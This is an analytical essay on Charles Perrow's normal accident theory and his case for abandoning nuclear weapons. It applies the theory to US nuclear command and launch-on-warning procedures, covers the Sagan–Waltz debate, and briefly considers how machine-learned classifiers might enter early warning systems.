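# Normal accident theory's case for abandoning nuclear weapons, and what AI changes

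## The theory and the nuclear command system

Normal accident theory is a sociological theory of why certain technologies have disastrous accidents even when careful people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out at length in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that if the parts of a system can affect one another in unforeseen ways, and trouble spreads faster than people can stop it, the system will sooner or later have an accident that no safeguard prevents. Some of these systems could kill so many people that even one accident would be too many. Perrow counted nuclear weapons among these and wanted the weapons abandoned.

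Officials call the system for deciding when to use nuclear weapons "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3), or nuclear command for short. It consists of the sensors, computers, communications, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry or withhold orders to use the weapons. Perrow's theory applies to this system as much as to the warheads, and this system is where militaries might install software that learns from data.

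### System accidents

Perrow sorted accidents by how the failures combine. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence the designers anticipated, as when a dam gives way and floods the valley below. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, and the operators cannot understand what is happening for some critical period. "Normal" means that the possibility is built into the system, not that such accidents are frequent. *Book Review*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of Perrow's book for a university course, gives his rough numbers for nuclear power: of about 3,000 event reports a year, a tenth describe accidents and the rest lesser incidents, and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, are system accidents.

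Three Mile Island is the model case. On 28 March 1979 two pumps in the plant's secondary cooling circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked past some seals and caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown the valves were closed. Pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling circuit and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let coolant drain out. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had shut, but as Perrow explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), it registered only that a signal to shut had been sent. All four failures came within thirteen seconds, and the operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together they produced readings that made no sense.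 Pressure was falling in the reactor and rising in the tank that regulates it, and no gauge measured the water level in the core. Fearing that the tank would overfill, the operators cut back the emergency water supply, as their training told them to, and more than half of the core melted.

Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, blamed the operators. Perrow replied that a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same thing in a similar accident eighteen months before, and that the company's own experts had disagreed about whether it was a mistake. But an engineer at another utility had foreseen the interaction and described the dynamics of the accident in a report that reached the federal regulator in November 1977. Perrow called the report prescient, but held that such warnings stand out from the mass of other paperwork only afterwards. "Unforeseen" then has to mean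 unforeseen by the people who could have acted on it in time. This is a weaker claim than that nobody could have known, but it is more useful for judging a system in which people have minutes to act.

### Complexity and coupling

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or incomprehensible ways. Perrow called the opposite kind of system linear: its parts interact in an expected and visible order. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) he listed eight marks of a complex system:

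- Proximity: unrelated parts sit so close together that one fire or explosion can disable both.
- Common-mode connections: several parts depend on one shared component, and its failure hits them all at once.
- Interconnected subsystems: trouble in one section crosses into another.
- Limited substitutions: people and materials are too specialised to stand in for one another.
- Feedback loops: what happens late in a process comes back and alters an earlier stage, sometimes to the designers' surprise.
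- Multiple, interacting controls: adjusting one setting changes what the others do.
- Indirect information: operators have to infer the state of the system from instruments that measure something else, like the valve light at Three Mile Island.
- Limited understanding: nobody fully grasps some of the processes.

Tight coupling is the absence of slack, so that what happens in one part quickly affects the next. It has six marks:

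- No delays: the process will not wait while people think.
- Invariant sequences: the steps must come in one order.
- One method: only one route leads to the goal.
- Little slack: there are few spare supplies, machines or staff.
- Designed-in buffers: the only backups are the ones that designers provided beforehand.
- Designed-in substitutions: only replacements that somebody planned for will fit.

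In a loosely coupled system, by contrast, buffers and substitutes are often available by luck. For example, a university that loses a teacher can find another or move the course to the spring.

Perrow treated complexity and coupling as independent and drew them as the two axes of a chart.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam: a failure is easy to understand and very hard to stop | Nuclear power plant: failures combine in puzzling ways and spread fast |
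| Loose coupling | Post office: problems are plain and can wait | University: surprises are common and there is time to adjust |

Perrow put both nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning in the tightly coupled, complex corner of his chart. He placed systems by judgement, since neither axis has a unit, and small differences may matter a lot. He guessed that perhaps 90 per cent of interactions are linear in the systems most prone to normal accidents, compared with 99 per cent in safer ones. A system's position can also change, as when air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow flight lanes kept aircraft apart.

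Systems that are both tightly coupled and complex pose an organisational problem. Decisions must be made centrally when events move fast, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole. But the people nearest the equipment have the best chance of working out what is wrong when small failures combine in strange ways, and they need the freedom to act on it. Perrow found no clear way to combine central control with local freedom short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

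### From sensor to launch

The United States has published more about its nuclear command system than any other country has about its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the command system consists of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. The hardest case for it is an attack by Russian land-based missiles, which take about 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines near the American coast might take half as long.

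Satellites would be the first to detect a launch. Six in geostationary orbit look for its heat, and with a network of lower satellites they can detect a ballistic missile anywhere on Earth within seconds, according to an analyst quoted in The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). Ground radars in places like Alaska, Greenland and Britain would track the missiles later in their flight. The sensors have to find a launch against a background that includes the aurora and the glare of the sun.

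Computers then turn the signals into reports. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces. The manual is unusually concrete, though newer procedures may have replaced some of it. A control station in Colorado merges the satellite data into event reports. The network sends each message twice, over a fast peacetime link and over a slower link that should survive an attack, and software at the receiving end deletes the duplicate. The same satellites and control station also supply warnings to American forces abroad, whose commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster. In Perrow's terms, the shared equipment is a common-mode connection, because a fault in it could disturb both kinds of warning.

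Next, officers judge whether the report is real and whether it threatens North America. They consider the international situation and look for confirmation from two sensors that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. The military calls this dual phenomenology. It lowers the rate of false reports, but according to the manual, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated."

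If the threat survives those checks, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options. The president can then order a launch without anyone's agreement. To give the order, the president reads out identifying codes from a card, the Pentagon confirms them, and the order goes to the launch crews. Nobody can call the missiles back once the crews have launched them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, as saying that the war room would take about a minute to act, the land-based Minuteman missiles two minutes to fire, and the submarines fifteen.

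*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016), which argues for taking the missiles off alert, gives the fullest public timings for the earlier steps.

| Step | Minutes available |
|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | Up to 3 |
| Computers process the data and officers assess it | 3 to 4 |
| Commanders brief the president | 1 at most |
| The president decides | 12 at most |
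| The war room acts on the order | About 1 |
| Minuteman missiles fire | About 2 |

Analysts disagree about how much time the president would have to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three. The flight time is fixed, so the estimates must differ in how much time they allow for everything else. A 1975 RAND study allowed about seven minutes between the president's decision and the Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude. Subtracting those seven minutes, and another eight for detection, assessment and briefing, from a thirty-minute flight leaves fifteen, before any allowance for getting the president and the advisers on the line. Twelve minutes is therefore close to the maximum. Assessment may also take longer than planned. In two past false alarms, the warning crews reportedly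 needed eight minutes, and their superiors relieved them of duty for it.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argue that leaders would move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, so the process should not be drawn as a conveyor belt. They see a nuclear strike as one of several possible outcomes, with no presumption in its favour, and the president may also wait. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, recalled instead that planners had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. The two accounts are compatible on formal authority but differ over what a frightened group would do with a script and ten minutes to decide, which no peacetime exercise can settle.

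### Launch on warning

All this haste is needed for launch on warning, the option of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before it lands. The option exists because silos cannot move. Bombers can take off and submarines at sea are very hard to find, but a land-based missile left in its silo may be destroyed. American officials prefer the phrase "launch under attack", which they say implies confirmation from several independent sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists answers that nobody can be sure of a nuclear attack until something explodes. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two phrases identically, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified records.

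Those records document a long quarrel inside the government. Harold Brown, later defence secretary, thought in 1970 that the option would make a Soviet strike on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House security staff, urged his superiors to cancel it because the warning systems were "just not good enough". The government kept the option, and its official policy since then has been to maintain the ability without relying on it. Only a massive strike on the silos would create real pressure to use it, and Chambers and colleagues regard such a strike as extremely unlikely.

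Russia appears to have a similar posture, judging from Vladimir Putin's remarks in 2018. China is moving towards one. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of a December 2025 Pentagon report, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile about 90 seconds after launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes.

Launch on warning worsens a problem that every nuclear force faces. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never detonate or be launched otherwise, whether through accident, unauthorised action or a mistaken belief that an attack is under way. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, credit Peter Stein and Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never dilemma". Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. For example, an extra lock or a second confirmation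 makes a wrongful launch less likely, but could also block or delay a legitimate one.

Crews who send missile warnings to forces abroad face a smaller version of the same problem. Under the rules in Hayes's manual, releasing a report of a launch that never happened is a "false report", and failing to release a valid one is a "mission failure". In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to send a warning, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one. This saves time, but a crisis is also when a mistaken message could do the most harm.

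### Rules and learning

Warning systems have relied on automation for decades, and most of the automation described in the public record follows written rules. The software that deletes duplicate messages, for example, uses a definition of "duplicate" that someone wrote, so if it discards the wrong message, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code.

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written by a designer. Image classifiers and language models are familiar examples. Suppose a military wants software to tell missile launches from other sources of heat. Engineers could write rules specifying the brightness, duration and path that count as a launch. To build a learned component instead, they would collect and label recordings of launches, fires and sun glare, then run a training procedure that adjusts a very large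 set of numbers until the program's answers mostly match the labels. The engineers choose the examples and the measure of success, but the criterion the program uses comes out of the training. They usually cannot work out that criterion from the numbers, so they learn how the program behaves mainly by testing it.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that researchers in China are optimistic that artificial intelligence can separate true alarms from false ones. It warns that this confidence could weaken the practice of requiring two independent kinds of sensor.

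Whether a component learned its behaviour or follows hand-written rules is separate from how much authority it has. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that in a nuclear war would have launched missiles carrying radio equipment instead of warheads, to broadcast the launch order to any surviving forces. Perimeter automated a great deal, though it dates from an age of hand-written rules. A learned classifier might only show a percentage to an officer, who would still have three or four minutes to decide how much to trust it.

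## Perrow's argument for abandoning nuclear weapons

A system may be certain to have accidents and still be worth keeping. Aircraft sometimes crash, and Perrow wanted to make flying safer, not to end it. His case against nuclear weapons, which he made in the closing chapter of *Normal Accidents*, therefore needs more than complexity and coupling. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons and the organisations that control them form systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.
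2. Any such system will sooner or later have a system accident.
3. An accident with nuclear weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, most of whom never agreed to the risk.
4. Better equipment, training and management can make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.
5. Society could do without the weapons at a cost that is small beside the possible harm.

Perrow concluded from these points that society should give up nuclear weapons. His theory of accidents addresses complexity, inevitability and the limits of improvement, but not what the world would lose by giving up the weapons. His critics have challenged him most strongly on that question.

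### Which technologies to give up

Perrow sorted technologies on a second chart, which *Book Review* describes. One axis is "net catastrophic potential", the harm that system accidents and ordinary component failures could cause combined. The other is the cost of alternatives, which is the cost to society of getting the same benefits another way or going without them. Curves divide the chart into three regions, one for each policy.

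| Policy | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons | High potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives |
| Restrict | Some marine transport, DNA research | Somewhat lower risk, dearer alternatives or large possible benefits |
| Tolerate and improve | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highway safety | Low risk, costly alternatives, or both |

Perrow judged catastrophic potential by who would die as well as how many. He left operators out of the count and treated the deaths of more than about 100 passengers as a catastrophe. He gave the most weight to bystanders and future generations, because they get little or nothing in return for the danger. By that measure, he ranked nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one species into another) highest, with possible deaths in the thousands or millions. He ranked chemical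 plants lower, with deaths normally in the hundreds.

He called this balancing "impressionistic", and his estimate for the chemical industry soon proved too low by a factor of ten or more. In December of 1984, the year the book appeared, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by the figures he later gave in *Accidents, Normal*. An error of that size would not move nuclear weapons out of the top rank, since a single warhead can destroy a city.

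The cost of alternatives matters more to the result. Gene splicing had the same rank as nuclear weapons for catastrophic potential, yet Perrow wanted only to restrict it, presumably because its possible benefits were so large. He named solar energy and safer coal plants as substitutes for nuclear power. He offered less on alternatives to nuclear weapons, but denied that any "technological imperative" obliges society to have them. In a passage quoted in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a reader's page-by-page transcription of the later edition, he listed unilateral nuclear disarmament among the social experiments that corporate and military leaders refuse to risk, and called it "a risky venture" that could reduce nuclear accidents and help the economy. Near the end of the book, in lines reproduced by CAIDA, an internet research centre, he warned against the preconception that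 "military superiority and private profits are worth the risks". Defenders of nuclear weapons would say that this leaves out the weapons' main benefit, preventing war.

### Detonations and false alarms

Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling lists "nuclear weapons accidents" and "military early warning" separately, and the two involve different dangers. A crash or fire might set off a warhead or scatter its plutonium. A warning system might falsely report an attack, and leaders might respond with nuclear weapons.

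In his chapter on space, weapons and DNA, Perrow was fairly calm about false reports. Atmospheric disturbances, flocks of birds and space launches set off the sensors so often that the system, he guessed, "probably has its responses worked out quite well". He described two false alarms, three days apart in 1980, at NORAD, the North American command that runs the warning centre. The crews recognised the second as false within three minutes, because neither satellites nor radars had detected any missiles. The cause was a 46-cent chip in a device that passed messages to the command posts. Perrow compared the problem to the valve light at Three Mile Island, because NORAD's staff knew what they had instructed the device to send but had no display of what it actually sent.

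These passages suggest that he thought false alarms were less likely to end in disaster than early warning's position on his chart implies. He had found hidden interactions in early warning, but also independent sensors that let people work out what was happening despite them. His recommendation does not depend on which danger is more likely, but by his own standard of catastrophic potential, accidental war should weigh more heavily than accidental detonation. A warhead detonating in its silo would devastate a region, while a mistaken launch could start a full nuclear exchange.

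### Why better safeguards are not enough

Perrow wrote that quality control, training and better design "will help, but will not be sufficient". He had similarly called the reforms that followed Three Mile Island "useful, if minor, steps". He gave two reasons why some danger would remain.

Safeguards are themselves parts, which can fail and interact with other parts. Perrow drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced common-mode failures to the complexity that engineers add to their designs, often to prevent such failures. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee insisted on an extra piece of zirconium sheet. The flow of liquid sodium tore the sheet loose, it blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, so it shows that a safeguard can do harm, but not that safeguards produce system accidents.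 The publisher of the updated edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* adds the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Suppose a detector gives a false report on one day in 1,000. If a second detector fails just as often and independently, both will be wrong together on one day in a million. But if one in twenty of the failures has a cause that affects both detectors, they will be wrong together about once in 20,000 days. The second detector is still worth installing, because joint false reports are twenty times rarer than false reports from a single detector. But they are fifty times as common as the designers might have claimed. Perrow's argument depends on some risk of joint failure remaining, but it does not require that backups do more harm than good.

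Safeguards can also change how people behave. In *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a published debate on the spread of nuclear weapons, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warns against giving new nuclear states broad help with weapon safety, because their leaders might conclude that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. Sagan also argues that organisations add backups for poor reasons. After an accident they need to appear to be doing something, and a new backup system brings money and staff to whichever unit runs it.

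Perrow's other reason is that tight coupling requires central control, which conflicts with the local freedom that complexity requires. He knew of no organisation that managed both, so he expected every nuclear plant to be badly run in one way or the other, however good its staff.

Nuclear command has the same conflict in a severe form. Launch crews must obey a valid order within minutes, and only the president may give one. Yet the technicians who work with a sensor every day are the most likely to know when a strange reading comes from a faulty part. If they were free to withhold warnings they doubted, they could also withhold a real one.

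Some people who saw this problem in nuclear power proposed solving it with military discipline. Perrow thought highly centralised, authoritarian organisations might do harm of their own, and he noted that two nuclear submarines had sunk with all their crew. Supporters of high reliability theory, the rival view that well-run organisations can operate hazardous technology with very few serious failures, answer that training and a strong shared culture can teach local operators to act quickly and still act alike. Sagan replies that such a culture can also make people protective of the organisation's reputation and willing to hide its mistakes. Perrow bases his claim that nobody can combine the two kinds of control on having found no example, so a convincing example would refute it.

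### Perrow's later versions

In an afterword to the 1999 edition, Perrow adopted two ideas from Sagan's work on nuclear accidents: that risky organisations often have unclear goals and learn the wrong lessons from events, and that groups inside them pursue their own interests at the expense of safety. Both ideas made him more pessimistic, but they also changed the argument by attributing accidents to how people run a system as well as to its structure. People can at least try to run a system differently.

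In *Accidents, Normal* two years later, he proposed a wider range of remedies. Systems with great catastrophic potential should "be abandoned, scaled back sharply", or redesigned to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He still listed nuclear weapons among the systems that call for action, and the actions he proposed include making operators bear the cost of accidents, reducing the scale of operations, loosening the coupling and "even shutting some down". For nuclear weapons, this would allow smaller arsenals or slower launch procedures as well as abolition, so a government that rejects the case for disarmament could still accept many of his proposals.

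He also reported that the best-known disasters since 1984, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. This is awkward for his theory because, if he is right, these disasters provide little evidence about whether complexity makes catastrophe inevitable, and a critic could say that competent management would have prevented them all.

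Perrow answered that preventable accidents keep happening for reasons that are nearly as hard to remove. Managers press for output, investigators often have an interest in blaming operators because that spares the organisation an expensive redesign, and the public suffers much of the harm. Since net catastrophic potential includes component failures, he could drop the claim that the fatal accident must be a system accident and keep his recommendation. But the recommendation would then rest on a judgement about institutions, and other institutions might do better.

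For decades, hundreds of plants had held enough poison for a disaster on Bhopal's scale, but only the Bhopal plant had produced one. Perrow concluded that it is hard to have a catastrophe, because a large release must coincide with wind blowing towards people, a lack of warning and a failure of the emergency services. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with Bhopal's potential, but each lacked at least one of the other conditions.

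The 17 releases that did not become catastrophes are limited evidence that the risk is low. If every release had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe, that chance could have been as high as 16 per cent and there would still have been a one-in-twenty probability that none of the 17 did.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails once missiles are launched. Perrow's reasoning applies before then, because many things would have to go wrong to cause a mistaken launch: a false report, a failure of the cross-checks, and a president who believed the report and chose to act on it. This helps to explain why no false alarm has led to war. Luck protected people near chemical plants because chance decides whether a gas cloud drifts over a town. It would be of little use after a launch, since military planners have already aimed the missiles.

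Perrow restated his argument plainly after the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Government and business can always do more to prevent accidents, Perrow (2011) wrote, but some complex systems "are just too dangerous to exist". He was writing about high-risk systems in general, not only weapons. Still, he evidently had not dropped the case for abandonment when he set out a wider range of options in 2001.

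### How often is "inevitable"?

Even an improbable event will almost certainly happen given enough years, if the risk each year stays the same. If the chance of a catastrophic accident is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance each year | Chance of at least one in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 per cent |
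| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent |

Perrow's word "inevitable" fits every row of this table, but few governments would adopt the same policy for all of them. He knew that inevitable accidents can be rare, and remarked that it is normal for us to die although we only do it once. His theory identifies systems in which an accident can get past every safeguard, but it gives no value for *p*.

The formula also assumes that the risk does not fall. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every ten years as engineers and officers learn from their mistakes, the chance of ever having the accident is only about 18 per cent, however long the weapons exist. Perrow accepted that such learning had made air traffic control safer. To call a nuclear accident inevitable, he has to claim that learning in nuclear command will eventually stop or be forgotten.

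In support, Perrow quoted a chemical plant engineer who feared, after an explosion, that staff would leave and that "time will erode the memory of the catastrophe". He also cited a study of oil refineries in which the largest and most complex plants were also the oldest, at about 70 years. Their owners had been modifying and linking processes for longer than anyone working there could remember. An arsenal that governments keep modernising might age the same way. Neither example comes from a nuclear force, so they show only that risk need not fall with experience.

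Defenders of the argument can also say that a small *p* doesn't justify keeping nuclear weapons when the stakes are this high. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a one in 10,000 chance of crashing. He asks what chance could be acceptable if the accident might end civilisation. This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on the risk being low. But a passenger loses little by staying at home, and the comparison doesn't show whether the world could give up nuclear weapons as easily.

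### Judging complexity by eye

Perrow placed systems on his charts by judgement. A critic may therefore suspect that an analyst who knows which systems have had strange accidents will call those systems complex, then cite the accidents as confirmation. In *Beyond Body Counts*, a 1984 review, the Harvard policy scholar Steven Kelman put this worry in terms of expertise. He doubted that a sociologist knew how far experience and engineering could make interactions less surprising, which he considered a question for engineers. Kelman knew risk assessment and found Perrow's treatment of it oversimplified, and he feared that the same might be true of fields he knew less well.

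The best reply to the objection that Perrow's concepts are hopelessly vague comes from refinery research. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow reported that Frederick Wolf, a chemical engineer, and Eli Berniker had found a way to measure complexity and coupling in chemical plants, and that their results supported his theory. Perrow also defined an expert as someone who solves problems better than other people but "runs a higher risk than others of posing the wrong problem". Engineers at Three Mile Island, for example, had analysed single failures well but missed the combination that caused the accident.

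But judging by eye can also lead to the error that Kelman feared. Before the year 2000, many people expected computers that could not handle the new date to set off failures across whole economies. Perrow admitted afterwards that the world was "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". Many small systems did fail, but the failures did not spread. Perrow credited much of this to repairs made beforehand, and suggested that large systems can resemble webs in which people find unplanned ways around a break.

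The coupling and complexity of nuclear command are harder to measure than those of a refinery. Many refineries have comparable accident records, but there are only nine nuclear-armed states, all of them secretive. It is fairly clear that nuclear command is tightly coupled, because a missile's flight time limits the time available to respond. Its complexity is more open to argument, because judging it requires knowing which parts share equipment, software or assumptions.

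### Does deterrence prevent war?

Perrow put nuclear weapons among the technologies that could be replaced with little loss. If the weapons prevent wars between great powers, that classification is wrong, and so is his recommendation to abandon them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the strongest version of this objection. He argued that leaders can see without subtle calculation that a nuclear war would ruin them, and that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to hold them back. *More Will Be Worse* quotes his conclusion that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero". He thought the gradual spread of the weapons was more to be welcomed than feared. Accidents did not trouble him much, because he thought every government that owns such weapons has a powerful reason to look after them. In a 2010 exchange that Merry recalls in *A TNI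 Classic*, Waltz wrote that abolition would "make the world safe for the fighting of World War III".

In his reply, Sagan argues that deterrence is stable only if no state attacks a rival before the rival's arsenal is ready, each side's weapons can survive a first strike, and nobody uses the weapons by accident or without authority. A rational government would ensure all three, but real governments act through military organisations with fixed routines and interests of their own. A missile wing may not report its mistakes, even though safety is in the national interest. Sagan's archival research on American nuclear accidents convinced him that the danger was real.

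Sagan also disputes Waltz's claim that states with nuclear weapons had never fought one another. In *Sagan Responds*, he points to the Kargil War of 1999, in which more than 1,000 Indian and Pakistani soldiers died. He says Pakistan's generals had treated their new arsenal as a shield behind which they could send troops into Indian-held Kashmir. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, reports his view that deterrence in South Asia will eventually break down. Kargil refutes Waltz's statement taken literally, but it weakens his broader claim less, because the fighting stayed limited, as Waltz would have predicted for two nuclear powers.

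The disagreement turns on a comparison. Let *w* be the chance per year of a major conventional war in a world without nuclear weapons, and *v* the chance in a world with them. Let *a* be the yearly chance of nuclear war, by accident or intention, while the weapons exist. If a conventional war would kill *C* people and a nuclear war *N*, the weapons save lives on average only if

(*w* − *v*) × *C* > *a* × *N*.

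If a nuclear war would kill ten times as many people, the weapons must prevent more than ten conventional wars for every nuclear war they make possible. Waltz thinks *a* and *v* are both close to zero, while Sagan thinks *a* is large enough to matter. Nobody can observe *w*, because there has been no period since 1945 without nuclear weapons. The comparison also makes disarmament look better than it is, because it leaves out the chance that a state would secretly rebuild its arsenal and use it.

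Perrow would have disliked the formula. He objected to risk assessors who treat 50 deaths scattered across a state the same as 50 deaths in a town of 100 people, because the second destroys a community. Counting that loss would raise the weight on the nuclear side, but it would not determine the size of *w*. Perrow's theory cannot determine it either, because it explains how systems fail, not what keeps states from attacking each other.

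### One state at a time

A state that gives up its nuclear weapons still faces the danger from other states' weapons, whereas a company that closes its reactor ends the danger from that reactor once the fuel is safe. Waltz thought that no amount of American disarmament would persuade hostile countries to follow, because they fear America's conventional forces and regard nuclear weapons as their only protection. In *Waltz Responds*, he also asked what anyone would do if all states agreed to disarm and a major state was then found to have secretly rebuilt a large arsenal. He did not believe that others would attack it with conventional weapons.

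Sagan takes enforcement seriously. In his 1993 book on nuclear accidents, he called abolition too utopian to consider, partly because secret rearmament might be more dangerous than the existing order. By 2010 he favoured working towards abolition through negotiated reductions and new verification methods, and stressed that the United States would not disarm alone. He called nuclear weapons "a dangerous deterrent" that had been necessary in the past.

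Perrow, by contrast, was willing to contemplate disarming alone, and his theory gives some support for it. If the United States had no nuclear weapons, none of its warheads could explode by accident and no president could launch them on a false report. Russian officers would also have one less reason to mistake a harmless rocket for an American nuclear strike. The United States would gain these benefits even if no other country disarmed. The risks would depend on how rivals behaved towards a country that could no longer retaliate in kind, so assessing them means returning to Waltz's argument.

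Scaling back is easier to defend than abandoning nuclear weapons. Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to become more like the newest nuclear states, with very small forces and warheads stored apart from their missiles. Waltz's own reasoning supports this, because if the mere possibility of retaliation deters an attacker, a small force that takes days to assemble should deter too, provided it can survive an attack. A believer in deterrence could accept Perrow's diagnosis and choose the milder remedies he offered in 2001.

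### The argument in disarmament diplomacy

Borrie brought Perrow's theory into diplomacy at the Vienna conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in December 2014. Nuclear-armed states often cite the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 as evidence that their controls are adequate. Borrie answered with the story of a turkey whose confidence in the farmer grows with every meal until the farmer kills it the day before Thanksgiving. He added that deterrence requires complex and tightly coupled control systems, so deterrence itself creates a risk of accidents. That claim is too strong if small forces that are slow to launch can deter, but it fits the forces that the United States and Russia had on alert.

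According to The New York Review of Books, Daniel Frei, in an early 1980s study carried out with the United Nations institute's cooperation, agreed that the chances of an unauthorised nuclear war were "practically zero". This conflicts with the later view less than it seems to, because Frei was referring to a war that nobody in authority ordered, while a president who launched in response to a false alarm would be acting with full authority.

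Borrie used the theory for a more modest purpose than Perrow had. Following Sagan, he argued that those who believe governments can manage the weapons safely forever should have to prove it, and that secrecy about accidents weakens their claim. He suggested that whether deterrence works might be the wrong question to debate first. This argument is effective diplomacy because it lets states without nuclear weapons ask for evidence that only nuclear-armed states hold. But it sets aside the cost of alternatives, which Perrow needed to reach his conclusion. Even if no one can prove that the weapons are safe, the argument doesn't show that the world would be safer without them.

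The Vienna meeting was one of a series of conferences that led up to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use them. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. The treaty's preamble refers to the risk of detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design". People had worried about accidental nuclear war long before Perrow, and the worry doesn't depend on his theory, so this wording doesn't show that Borrie's paper influenced the drafters, though it could have.

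## Evidence from recorded nuclear accidents and false alarms

No warhead has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and no false alarm has led a government to launch. At face value, this record counts against Perrow's theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined the record more closely by searching formerly classified American archives for occasions when something had gone wrong.

### A test of two theories

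Sagan treated normal accident theory and high reliability theory as rivals, worked out what each predicts about organisations that handle dangerous technology, and compared the predictions with the conduct of the US military. Borrie reproduces Sagan's full list of contrasts between the theories, four of which matter most for the historical record.

| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
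|---|---|---|
| How much does safety matter to the organisation? | It comes first | It competes with other aims |
| What do backups do? | They make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | They often cause accidents, by adding complexity, hiding faults and encouraging risks |
| Can people train for emergencies? | Yes, through constant drills and simulations | Not for events that nobody imagined or wants to discuss |
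| Do organisations learn from accidents? | Yes, by trial and error | Poorly, because people deny responsibility and misreport events |

Nuclear forces are a hard test for normal accident theory because if good organisation can make a hazardous system safe, it should do so here. They have military discipline and large budgets, and everyone in them wants to avoid an accidental war.

However, an accident that stopped short of disaster is consistent with both theories. High reliability theorists expect people to make errors and catch them, and Perrow's followers expect near misses before an actual disaster. The number of incidents therefore does little to show which theory is right. Details are more useful, such as whether the backups were really independent and whether the organisation corrected the right fault afterwards.

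### October 1962

When the Cuban missile crisis began, the American warning radars faced north and none covered Cuba. NORAD hurriedly turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba and arranged for radars in Texas and Alabama to back it up. Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the Moorestown operators reported a missile due to land near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. The warning went out to all of NORAD, but 9.02 passed without an explosion.

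The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which relies on Sagan's book for this case, gives the causes. Someone at Moorestown was running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused the operators. The overlapping radars that should have checked the report were not working. Another facility normally told the operators when to expect satellites, but its staff had been given other work because of the crisis.

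This incident closely resembles what Perrow called a system accident. Each failure was minor, and nobody had foreseen the combination. The crisis helped cause several of the failures by forcing the military to improvise a radar network and move staff away from routine duties. Safeguards that look independent in peacetime may therefore weaken together when leaders most need them. But no safeguard had to work perfectly that morning, because nobody was about to retaliate for a single missile before it landed.

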